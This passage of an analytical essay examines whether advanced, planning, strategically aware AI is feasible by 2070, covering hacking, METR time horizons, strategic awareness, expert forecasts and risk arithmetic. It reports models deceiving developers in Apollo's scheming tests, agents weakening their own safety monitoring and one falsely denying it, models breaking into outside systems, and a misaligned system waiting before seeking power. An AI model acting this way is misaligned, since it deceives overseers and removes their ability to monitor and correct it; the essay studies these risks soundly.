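Hacking alone could satisfy the capability condition, and AI is well suited to it. *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026) notes that many of the hard parts are fairly easy to check, draw on broad knowledge and can be done in parallel. It estimates that software flaws were being found at well above the usual rate, but reports no rise in cybercrime.

Several developers have since disclosed that their models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. These break-ins show that the models can act against real targets, but not that they are better than the best human hackers, who might have found the same targets easy. Nobody has published results from a hacking contest like the persuasion contest that Hackenburg and colleagues ran.

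*My picture of the present in AI* gave a 60 percent chance that within six months the best AI could break into one of the ten most important consumer programs without human help, given $1 million of computation. The choice of reference date matters, because it gave 80 percent for the January 2026 versions of the same programs, which AI had not yet helped to patch.

Carlsmith measures capability against the world of 2021, so today's models are judged by what they could do to that year's software, which had far weaker protection against AI. By that standard, the best models might well outperform any human hacker, but this is inferred from their progress, and no one has tested it.

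### Planning

Nobody can tell directly from a system's output whether it planned, so the main evidence is how much AI agents can do alone.

METR measures this with the 50 percent time horizon. If a model has a horizon of two hours, it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people two hours. METR's original 2025 study found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From 2024 onward it doubled about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year.

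The measure has become less reliable as models have improved. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take people eight hours or more, so an estimate of a horizon of several days would depend on very few tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Their update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

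How much harder it is for AI to handle tasks ten times longer also depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's tasks with results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

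Agents' success also depends on the kind of work. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI could often complete projects that would take the best human experts many months, if it could check its progress easily and cheaply. On a random sample of engineering work inside an AI company, weighted by value, the best model would match a typical engineer only on tasks of about five hours.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI agents do much worse in daily work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. Internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks at work than the benchmark trends imply. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than those trends predicted.

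These limits are better evidence of weak capability than of an inability to plan, because a planner can make bad plans. A better objection to the claim that agents plan is that they may succeed through persistence. On long projects they often make large mistakes, notice that something isn't working and try again, which requires much less foresight than working out the consequences in advance.

*TasteVal* contains some evidence of foresight. When Jaffe and Sherburn kept Claude Opus 5.0 thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote numerical predictions of the results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. This is close to Carlsmith's description of planning, because the model chooses actions based on what it expects them to produce.

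Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the accuracy of such predictions by giving AI systems descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asking them to predict the scores. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Because training varies randomly, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of about 0.21. The best systems closed about half of the gap between those two errors, so their models of what an experiment will do are imperfect but clearly useful.

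The AI systems of 2026 very probably meet the planning condition. Carlsmith counted the game-playing program MuZero as a planner, so it would be hard to exclude agents that design a series of experiments, predict the results and change their approach when the predictions are wrong.

### Strategic awareness

A leading chatbot can explain what would happen if an AI system tried to stop people from turning it off. Strategic awareness requires a model to use that knowledge when planning, and it is harder to establish whether the chatbot would do so.

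In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave six models a goal and put them in simulated workplaces where deceiving their developers would help them achieve it. Five of the six deceived their developers in at least one test. When the researchers questioned OpenAI's o1 afterward, it kept up the deception in more than 85 percent of its answers.

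To do this, a model has to understand that people can stop it and that avoiding their oversight would help with its task. The tests were artificial, and the researchers supplied the goal and left the relevant information where the model would find it. But the definition only requires that a system can represent the effects of keeping power and use them in its planning, not that it discovers the opportunity without help.

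Other tests measure whether models understand their own situation. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, clearly better than chance but below the 0.92 that people scored.

AI systems can still be badly wrong about their surroundings. Anthropic examined several of the incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems, and concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A system that can't tell a simulation from the real world has a poor basis for any strategy. But the models had been told they were in a simulation, and people also tend to believe what they are told about an exercise.

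In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. The company thought the behavior might just be excessive persistence and said it had no satisfying explanation. Such cases can't show whether the agent understood that less monitoring would give it more freedom or was just removing an obstacle to its task.

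*My picture of the present in AI* judged in April that models were not plotting against people or especially inclined to seek power. It gave about a 0.5 percent chance that the best internal systems were scheming against their developers in a moderately coherent way. These estimates are reassuring about Carlsmith's fourth premise but have little bearing on the first. An APS system has to understand power but, like the couch potato in the reviewer's example, it may not want more of it.

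The evidence for strategic awareness is weaker than for planning, mainly because the clearest tests are artificial and used older models. But current models contain far more information about human institutions than the self-driving cars and game-playing programs that Carlsmith excluded, and they can use it in multi-step plans. Most of the remaining doubt is about how reliably they do so.

### Three readings of the definition

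Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that no existing system met the definition. People who assess the systems of 2026 mostly use other standards. Yudkowsky likened the Riemann proof to a private company announcing a huge stock of enriched uranium, while Naam thinks AI is impressive in real work but far below what influential forecasts imply. They disagree about how close AI is to being dangerous, but neither was judging it by Carlsmith's three conditions.

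There is a strong case that APS systems, as literally defined, already exist. The definition sets no minimum number of powerful tasks. AI has beaten world-champion debaters at persuasion by text and has solved research problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. The same general-purpose models can plan and contain a great deal of knowledge about power.

The tasks are arguably significant enough to support this conclusion. Changing a stranger's mind about a policy for a few months doesn't bring much power, but one model can hold an enormous number of conversations at once, which no debater can. Scientific research is also on Carlsmith's own list.

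Another problem is that the three properties are easiest to see in different tasks. The AI's advantage in persuasion came mostly from writing quickly, which needs little planning. Long engineering projects need much more planning, but it is less certain that the models outperform the best humans at them. The definition doesn't require a system to plan in the tasks where it excels, but Carlsmith's argument about danger is strongest if it does. A reader who cares mainly about the later premises may therefore reasonably want to see all three properties in the same task.

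If the literal reading is correct, the first premise is already true, 44 years before its deadline. Cost is not an obstacle, since companies already sell access to models like these.

Whether the AI systems of 2026 meet the definition is contested once we include Carlsmith's requirement that a system "~fully automate the tasks in question". Much depends on how broadly a task is defined. AI has automated persuading one person in a text chat, but not running a political campaign, because people still choose the message, find the audience and decide what to do with the result. Similarly, a Claude model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm by itself, but researchers at Anthropic still do much of the work in AI research.

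This requirement means little unless the tasks are reasonably large, because any job can be divided into pieces small enough for a machine to automate some of them completely. Carlsmith's examples, such as engineering and military strategy, are whole fields of work. Garfinkel likewise took the premise to mean the full automation of some large and important domains. On his reading, the systems of 2026 don't yet qualify. Mathematics is the closest candidate, because in October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres. But people chose the questions, and mathematicians are still working out what many of the answers mean.

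No AI system in 2026 comes close to Carlsmith's stricter threshold, at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. The capability tests above all took place on a computer, so they provide no evidence that AI can do the work of a nurse or a plumber. Models also still do worse than people at some computer work that depends on judgment.

Economic evidence also suggests that machines haven't reached that threshold. In April, *My picture of the present in AI* reported no large, widespread labor market effects and estimated that AI contributed about 0.5 percent of American output, excluding investment. Employers take time to adopt new technology, so these figures would lag behind what AI can do. But if machines could already do almost every job for less money, companies would be unlikely to still pay engineers to check the machines' work.

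## How have forecasts moved since 2022?

Most forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did in 2022. The forecasts Carlsmith cited in 2021 from Metaculus's AGI question and the survey of AI researchers have both moved earlier by more than ten years. Carlsmith appears to have published no update to his 65 percent estimate for the first premise.

### Two questions on Metaculus

The Metaculus AGI question that Carlsmith cited is now about "weakly general AI". According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, its median forecast was 2050 in early 2020 and later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The question was still open after January 2026. The median was June 2028 in June and September 2027 in late October.

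The question about the abilities of a typical college graduate was still open even though AI was settling famous research problems, probably in part because a single system has to pass all four tests, including a 1980s video game that AI companies have little reason to care about. In October, forecasters still put a 25 percent probability on dates before 23 September 2026, even though those dates had already passed. Some may have thought that an existing system would qualify once somebody tested it, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

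Metaculus also has a stricter question about "general AI". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its rules, which require general robotic abilities and include a coding benchmark and a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send images and audio. The January 2022 median comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), and the other rows come from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and later forecasts on the same site.

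| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 2055 | – |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The median forecast moved earlier by 25 years in about three years, then later by three years during 2025, and has since reversed most of that delay. The upper end of the range matters more for a 2070 deadline. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that general AI would arrive after June 2045. A year later, they gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2036.

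80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, criticizes the definition as both too strict and too loose. An AI system could help with scientific research but fail the test because robotics is behind, or it could pass without being able to carry out long projects or come up with new scientific ideas. Both problems matter for the first premise, since an APS system doesn't need a body but does need to plan. The review also suggests that Metaculus may attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

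### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the group behind the 2016 survey, has repeated it three times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The group ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The last two columns show the date by which researchers saw a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

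| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the survey round a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two rounds. The date for every occupation had moved 28 years later by 2022 and has since moved 66 years earlier.

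The two dates are still 56 years apart, and AI Impacts can't explain why. Grace and colleagues point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. That difference probably explains some of the gap, but researchers would have to expect an extraordinary amount of disruption for it to explain half a century.

Forecasts also depend on how the same question is worded. In 2023, researchers who named a year for a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024) adds in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the published curves depend on judgments about how to fit a distribution to each person's few answers and how to combine the results.

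Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks are another reason for caution. AI Impacts had asked about 18 of these tasks in 2016, and for 15 of them the newer dates were later, even though the date for every task had moved earlier. In 2022 researchers didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but 80,000 Hours judges that it could certainly do so by 2024.

The 2024 survey also probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, where those companies publish less than they used to, and about 10 percent responded. The answers are two years old, so they don't reflect the advances of 2025 and 2026.

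### An expert panel in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a newer source, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026.

The institute defined AGI as an AI system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

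The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that the 80 percent outcome happens. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is 40 percent (80 percent of 50 percent), rising to 50 percent in about 2057 and 60 percent by 2065. If the rest of the probability is spread evenly up to 2100, the chance by 2070 is about 63 percent.

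These figures are for the panel's agreement, which might come years after the system itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrects a similar problem with an earlier question, for which the institute had presented predictions about what panelists would say as if they were ordinary probabilities.

The panel has also been too cautious about some recent progress. Its median expert expected the longest software task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes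 that a quarter of the experts gave only 30 percent. Understanding AI reported that Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026, 14 years before that deadline.

### Carlsmith's argument about predictable changes

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Carlsmith published the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that many people become much more worried about AI each time they try an impressive new model. This is reasonable if the model is better than they expected. But people who can already tell that the next model will worry them should be more worried now.

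The principle comes from probability theory. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is:

**credence now = Σ (chance of each outcome × credence after that outcome)**

Carlsmith's essay is about the overall risk from AI, but the same rule applies to the first premise. Suppose a reader gives it 65 percent now. They expect an 80 percent chance of rapid progress over the next five years, which would raise their credence to 90 percent, and a 20 percent chance that progress stalls, which would lower it to 40 percent. The weighted average is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40, or 80 percent, so the reader should either move to 80 percent now or admit that the later numbers are wrong.

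The rule covers the probability of a fixed claim, such as that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, but not median dates, which can move in a predictable direction without anyone making a mistake. For example, each year that passes without AGI rules out that year and pushes the median later. So the shift to earlier dates in the surveys doesn't prove that researchers reasoned badly, although a person who has been surprised in the same direction four times should suspect that their forecast is still too late.

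Carlsmith raised his estimate of catastrophe to above 10 percent in 2022 but didn't say how much of the increase came from the first premise. The shortened report in *Essays on Longtermism* restates his 2021 argument, and his 2025 essays are mostly about how to make advanced AI safe. It's hard to believe he would still choose 65 percent after the progress since 2021, but that doesn't justify attributing a higher number to him.

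### Aschenbrenner's reversal and other short forecasts

Aschenbrenner, who had given APS systems a 25 percent chance by 2070, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant AI models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He worked at OpenAI between the two forecasts.

His new argument extrapolated from recent models. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, he wrote, AI went from roughly a preschooler's level to a smart high-school student's. Training compute and the efficiency of methods were each roughly tripling every year. Developers were also turning chatbots into agents that could use tools and work for longer. If these trends continued, he argued, AI would make another jump of similar size by 2027.

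"Plausible" is very hard to reconcile with a forecast of only 25 percent by 2070, even though it isn't a probability. The extrapolation doesn't directly address his earlier view that strategic planning would be the hard part. He seems to have decided that planning would come with general capability, since an AI system that replaces a researcher has to plan the research. He soon started an investment fund focused on AI, so he now has a financial interest in being right, though he had also seen the technology unusually closely.

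Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has revised its forecasts in both directions. It published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and pushed its dates back later that year. Its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly speeds up the research that improves AI.

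Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast much less. At the end of 2011 he wrote that he was keeping his forecast for human-level AGI, which had a mean of 2028. In November 2026 he gave "Minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance before 2028, according to Digg. He defines it as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. In October 2026 his co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal. Hassabis's definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has suggested testing whether a system that knows only the science of 1911 could come up with general relativity.

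None of these is a forecast for APS systems. A system could meet Legg's milestone without beating the best humans at anything, whereas one that met Hassabis's would very probably be an APS system. Both men also run or help to run a company that is trying to build AGI, so one might expect them to exaggerate. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most.

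Forecasts of an early date depend mainly on AI taking over AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) tentatively extrapolates from recent trends that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, according to the same paper.

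### The case for long timelines

Perhaps the best argument for later dates came from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he expected the full automation of remote work to take about another 20 years.

Erdil's argument relies partly on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Mathematics is recent in evolutionary terms, and humans may not be very good at it. Perceiving the world and acting sensibly over long periods are much older abilities, so a machine may need far more computation to match them. Erdil also doubted that developers could keep increasing computation at the recent rate beyond about 2030. He doubted that AI could make up for this by improving software alone, because research needs experiments as well as ideas.

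In 2026, AI did extraordinary mathematics but still showed poor judgment in open-ended work, which fits the first part of this argument well. The rise from 1 to 26 percent at Anthropic is evidence against the argument, because people who supervise AI at a high level trust it with long stretches of work. But the figures come from one company in a field where AI can run many experiments on a computer, so they may not apply to other work.

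In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, because organizations adopt new technology slowly and often have to reorganize their work around it. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. This argument supports a forecast of slow economic change but gives little reason to doubt the first premise, which doesn't depend on adoption.

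Another of their arguments does challenge the premise. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance or human resistance limits how well anyone can do. If many of the tasks that bring power have such limits, superhuman skill at them may be impossible. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude did raise more in donations than professional canvassers, but only pennies were at stake.

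A small survey suggests that some researchers expect AGI soon even though they think it requires a fundamental breakthrough. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 percent thought AGI requires such a breakthrough. But 66 percent thought AGI already exists or will within five years, so at least 18 percent must have given both answers.

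Twenty years from 2025 is 2045, which is 25 years before Carlsmith's deadline, so someone who agrees with Erdil should put the first premise well above 50 percent. Someone with a lower forecast would have to expect an obstacle that money and several more generations of researchers probably can't overcome by 2070.

### What the newer forecasts imply for 2070

| Forecast | Milestone | Chance by 2070 |
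|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI, including robotics | more than 75% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | about 63% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | more than 50% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | less than 50% |

The last two milestones are much harder to reach than Carlsmith's, and LEAP's probably is too. An APS system has to beat the best humans, not just the 90th percentile, but only at some powerful tasks. A system that outperformed good professionals in every office job would very likely beat the best humans at a few of them. So although the LEAP experts' 63 percent is slightly below Carlsmith's 65 percent, their views imply a probability of about 63 percent or more for his first premise.

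Metaculus forecasters gave 75 percent by October 2036, so that figure is only a lower limit on their probability for 2070. How much to add for the remaining 34 years depends on what they think would explain a delay.

Forecasts with the same median in the 2030s can have quite different probabilities for 2070. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance by 2035 and thinks that, if AI hasn't arrived yet, its chance of arriving is the same every year. The probability that AI still hasn't arrived then halves every nine years and falls to about 3 percent by 2070, so this person's forecast for 2070 is about 97 percent.

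The second person thinks there is a 70 percent chance that today's methods are enough, in which case AI will arrive by 2045. Otherwise, in their view, something important is missing, and from 2045 there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody finds it. Over 25 years that comes to about 22 percent. Adding 22 percent of the remaining 30 percent to the 70 gives 77 percent by 2070, twenty points below the first person's forecast.

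Some forecasters who think AI could arrive very soon also take seriously the possibility of a delay lasting more than a century. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would come after 2195. Eli Lifland, his colleague and another of Carlsmith's reviewers, had a range from 2028 to 2165. Superintelligence is a much higher bar than an APS system, so these ranges can't be applied directly to the first premise.

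## How much does the forecast change the risk estimate?

If Carlsmith's other five numbers stay fixed, certainty about the first premise raises his estimate of catastrophe from about 5 percent to about 8 percent. The five later probabilities multiply to 7.9 percent, which is the chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then. The full estimate is therefore:

**risk by 2070 = probability of the first premise × 7.9%**

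| First premise | Who gave this number | Risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Wallace | 0.8% |
| 25% | Aschenbrenner in 2021 | 2.0% |
| 65% | Carlsmith | 5.1% |
| 80% | Superforecasters in 2023 | 6.3% |
| 100% | – | 7.9% |

Changing the forecast can lower the risk estimate much more than it can raise it. Cutting the forecast from 65 to 10 percent divides the risk by 6.5, while raising it to 100 percent multiplies the risk by only about 1.5.

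Carlsmith also tried low and high values for his premises and got totals from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Lowering the first premise alone to about 13 percent would bring the total down to 1 percent, but even raising it to 100 percent would bring the total up only to 7.9 percent, the product of his other five numbers. A total of 40 percent requires that product to be at least 40 percent, about five times as large. He added that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

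The forecast matters more to people who think APS systems are more dangerous. Raising it by ten percentage points adds 0.8 points to Carlsmith's total risk estimate. It adds nine points to Soares's, because his numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* imply a 90 percent chance of catastrophe if APS systems are feasible by 2070. He wrote that most of humanity's chance of survival came from the possibility of having more time than he expected.

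### The revision of May 2022

A higher probability for the first premise can't have been the only reason Carlsmith raised his total to above 10 percent in May 2022. He had already said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises, such as a system that seeks power without being an APS system. Even if he had raised the first premise to 100 percent and added two points, the total would have been 9.9 percent. If those two points also grew in proportion to the first premise, he would still have needed to raise that premise to about 91 percent to reach a total of 10 percent.

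Carlsmith later gave a different explanation. Soon after publishing the report, he noticed that his numbers implied a roughly 92 percent chance that humanity would be fine even if people built APS systems. He did not expect to feel that safe around machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. This is a reason to change the probabilities of the later premises, regardless of when APS systems arrive.

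If the first premise stayed at 65 percent, the other five must now multiply to more than 15 percent to give a total above 10 percent. Doubling the fifth premise from 40 to 80 percent would be enough. Carlsmith told Soares that he had been thinking about revising that premise, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to end in full disempowerment than he had assumed. But he published only the new total, so readers can't tell which numbers he changed.

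### A higher forecast and a lower risk

The superforecasters hired by Good Judgment were more confident than Carlsmith about the first premise and much less worried overall. These are their medians from May 2023:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
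| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2 percent. The last row shows 1 percent because it is the median of their separate answers about the total. The product of their medians is about twice Carlsmith's for the first three premises and about a fiftieth of his for the last three. They expected the dangerous technology to arrive and people to contain it, so raising their probability for the first premise to 100 percent would hardly change their total.

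Two of Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed even more. Kokotajlo and Thorstad gave the first premise almost the same probability, but Kokotajlo's overall risk estimate was 65 percent and Thorstad's was 0.00002 percent, which differ by a factor of more than three million.

### What an earlier arrival does to the other premises

The calculation so far assumes that the five later probabilities stay the same when the first one changes, which is often wrong. Each is an average over all the dates when APS systems might become feasible, from the 2020s to 2069. If a forecast rises because AI is progressing faster, the likely dates move earlier, and the later probabilities should change too.

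One effect of an earlier date is that researchers have less time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40 percent partly because he thought 50 years was a long time to make progress. If APS systems became feasible in 2030, researchers would have had only nine years, which raises the probability of the third premise. But Carlsmith told Soares that how easy alignment is seems largely unrelated to when AI arrives. An earlier date therefore matters more if alignment is hard, because more of the problem would still be unsolved.

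Earlier feasibility also gives failures more time to grow before the 2070 deadline. APS systems that became feasible in 2028 would have 42 years to spread, do a trillion dollars of damage and disempower humanity, compared with two years for systems that became feasible in 2068. This raises the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises. Carlsmith noted that a misaligned system might behave well long after deployment, until open power-seeking was worth the risk of getting caught. Two years could easily pass before that happened.

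The superforecasters' other answers fit this pattern. They gave a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070, but a 6 percent chance by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070. The second question is about a more capable kind of AI, so the later deadline can explain only part of the difference.

During the extra years, companies might also respond to a serious failure by recalling products, and governments might pass laws or agree on bans. Such responses would make each later year safer, so additional years would add less and less to the total risk. The extra years would not lower the total, though, because the fifth premise is about permanent disempowerment.

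An early date is also more likely if AI capabilities are rising quickly. Rapid progress leaves less time between the first alarming failures and systems that can do enormous harm. Much of Carlsmith's doubt about the fourth premise came from his expectation that people would first see and respond to a good number of smaller failures. Rapid progress weakens that reason for doubt and also makes the fifth premise more likely.

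Early arrival would also lower the risk in at least one way. An AI system could take over automated factories, laboratories and weapons more easily than ones that need human workers, and Carlsmith expected that much more of the world's infrastructure might be automated by the time people built APS systems. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, they will still need people for most physical work, which makes the fifth premise less likely at first. This protection would shrink over the following decades as more infrastructure was automated.

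The effect of earlier evidence is harder to predict. Carlsmith pointed out that timelines affect how much we can learn about future risks from today's systems. If APS systems are close, they probably resemble current models, so tests on those models are more informative. The results could raise or lower the probability of the third premise, depending on whether the models prove easy to control. Developers could also use the results to fix problems, which would lower the probability of the fourth. Carlsmith expected developers to have years of experience with systems similar enough to APS systems to be informative.

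On balance, an earlier arrival probably raises the later premises, mainly because of the longer period before 2070 and the shorter time to prepare. Suppose the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is 12 percent if APS systems become feasible before 2045, and 4 percent if they become feasible between 2045 and 2070. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the date can matter:

| Feasible before 2045 | Feasible 2045 to 2070 | First premise | Risk by 2070 |
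|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 32.5% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 60% | 5% | 65% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 12% |

The first two rows have the same first premise but different risks. The risk more than doubles from the first row to the last, but it could rise by only about half if Carlsmith's other numbers stayed fixed.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a mistake people can make when they divide a claim into many steps and multiply the probabilities. If they give every step a moderate probability, the product will be low however likely the claim is. Soares calculated that probabilities around 50 percent give about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. He worried that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate resulted mostly from this method.

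The mistake is in the numbers, not in multiplying them, for example when forecasters don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. The first premise avoids this problem because it has no earlier steps, but all the others depend on it. To estimate the later premises properly in 2021, a forecaster had to imagine a world with APS systems and then judge how dangerous it was. Carlsmith's later discomfort with being 92 percent sure of safety suggests that he hadn't fully imagined that world.

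Some other forecasters also distrusted the result of multiplying their six probabilities. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel wrote that his came to 0.4 percent, but that he would have guessed a couple of percent and that the number of steps might have biased him downward. Kokotajlo's actual view was also more pessimistic than his multiplied result. One superforecaster's probabilities multiply to 0.4 percent, but that person put the overall risk at 15 percent.

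Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require several things to happen. He gave Soares the example of someone who wins the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, gets struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. It would be foolish to estimate this as a single event. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how many conditions it has.

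He also added a shorter version of the argument to the report:

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and financially feasible | 65% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% |
| Unsafe ones disempower humans on a catastrophic scale | 20% |

The product is 4.6 percent, close to the original risk estimate. The second number is 35 percent instead of 40 because this version doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems.

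The agreement between the two versions is weak evidence that the estimate avoids the fallacy, because Carlsmith deliberately made the numbers consistent and admitted that he was already used to thinking in six steps. The first premise is 65 percent in both versions, so any bias from the number of steps must be in the later numbers. If those are too low, the forecast matters more than the opening calculation suggests, since each percentage point added to the first premise would raise the total risk by more.

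Soares suggested that Carlsmith also write an argument in which survival requires several conditions. In Soares's example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. He gave these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which imply a 22.5 percent chance of survival. He chose the numbers to illustrate the method, not as his own forecast. This argument gives humanity no chance of survival if advanced AI arrives in less than 20 years. Carlsmith objected that people would surely have some chance even without one of these conditions. His objection is sound, but the example shows how much the choice of steps can affect the estimate.

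In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates criticized such estimates from the other side. His best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was 1.6 percent, but he argued that averages mislead when the conditional probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. For instance, if the product of the five later premises' probabilities is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 20 percent, the average is about 10 percent, which is close to neither. The average is still the right number for a bet on whether the catastrophe will happen, but it gives little information about which of the two values is correct.

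### If the first premise comes true early

The 5 percent estimate of the risk by 2070 will change before then. Once advanced, planning, strategically aware AI is feasible, the first premise is true and the 65 percent forecast no longer affects the estimate. All the remaining uncertainty then comes from the later premises.

Carlsmith explained this with the example of a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10 percent chance that it is big enough to kill. The risk of death is therefore 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign one mile ahead. If the passenger gets that far and sees no sign, the risk rises to 10 percent.

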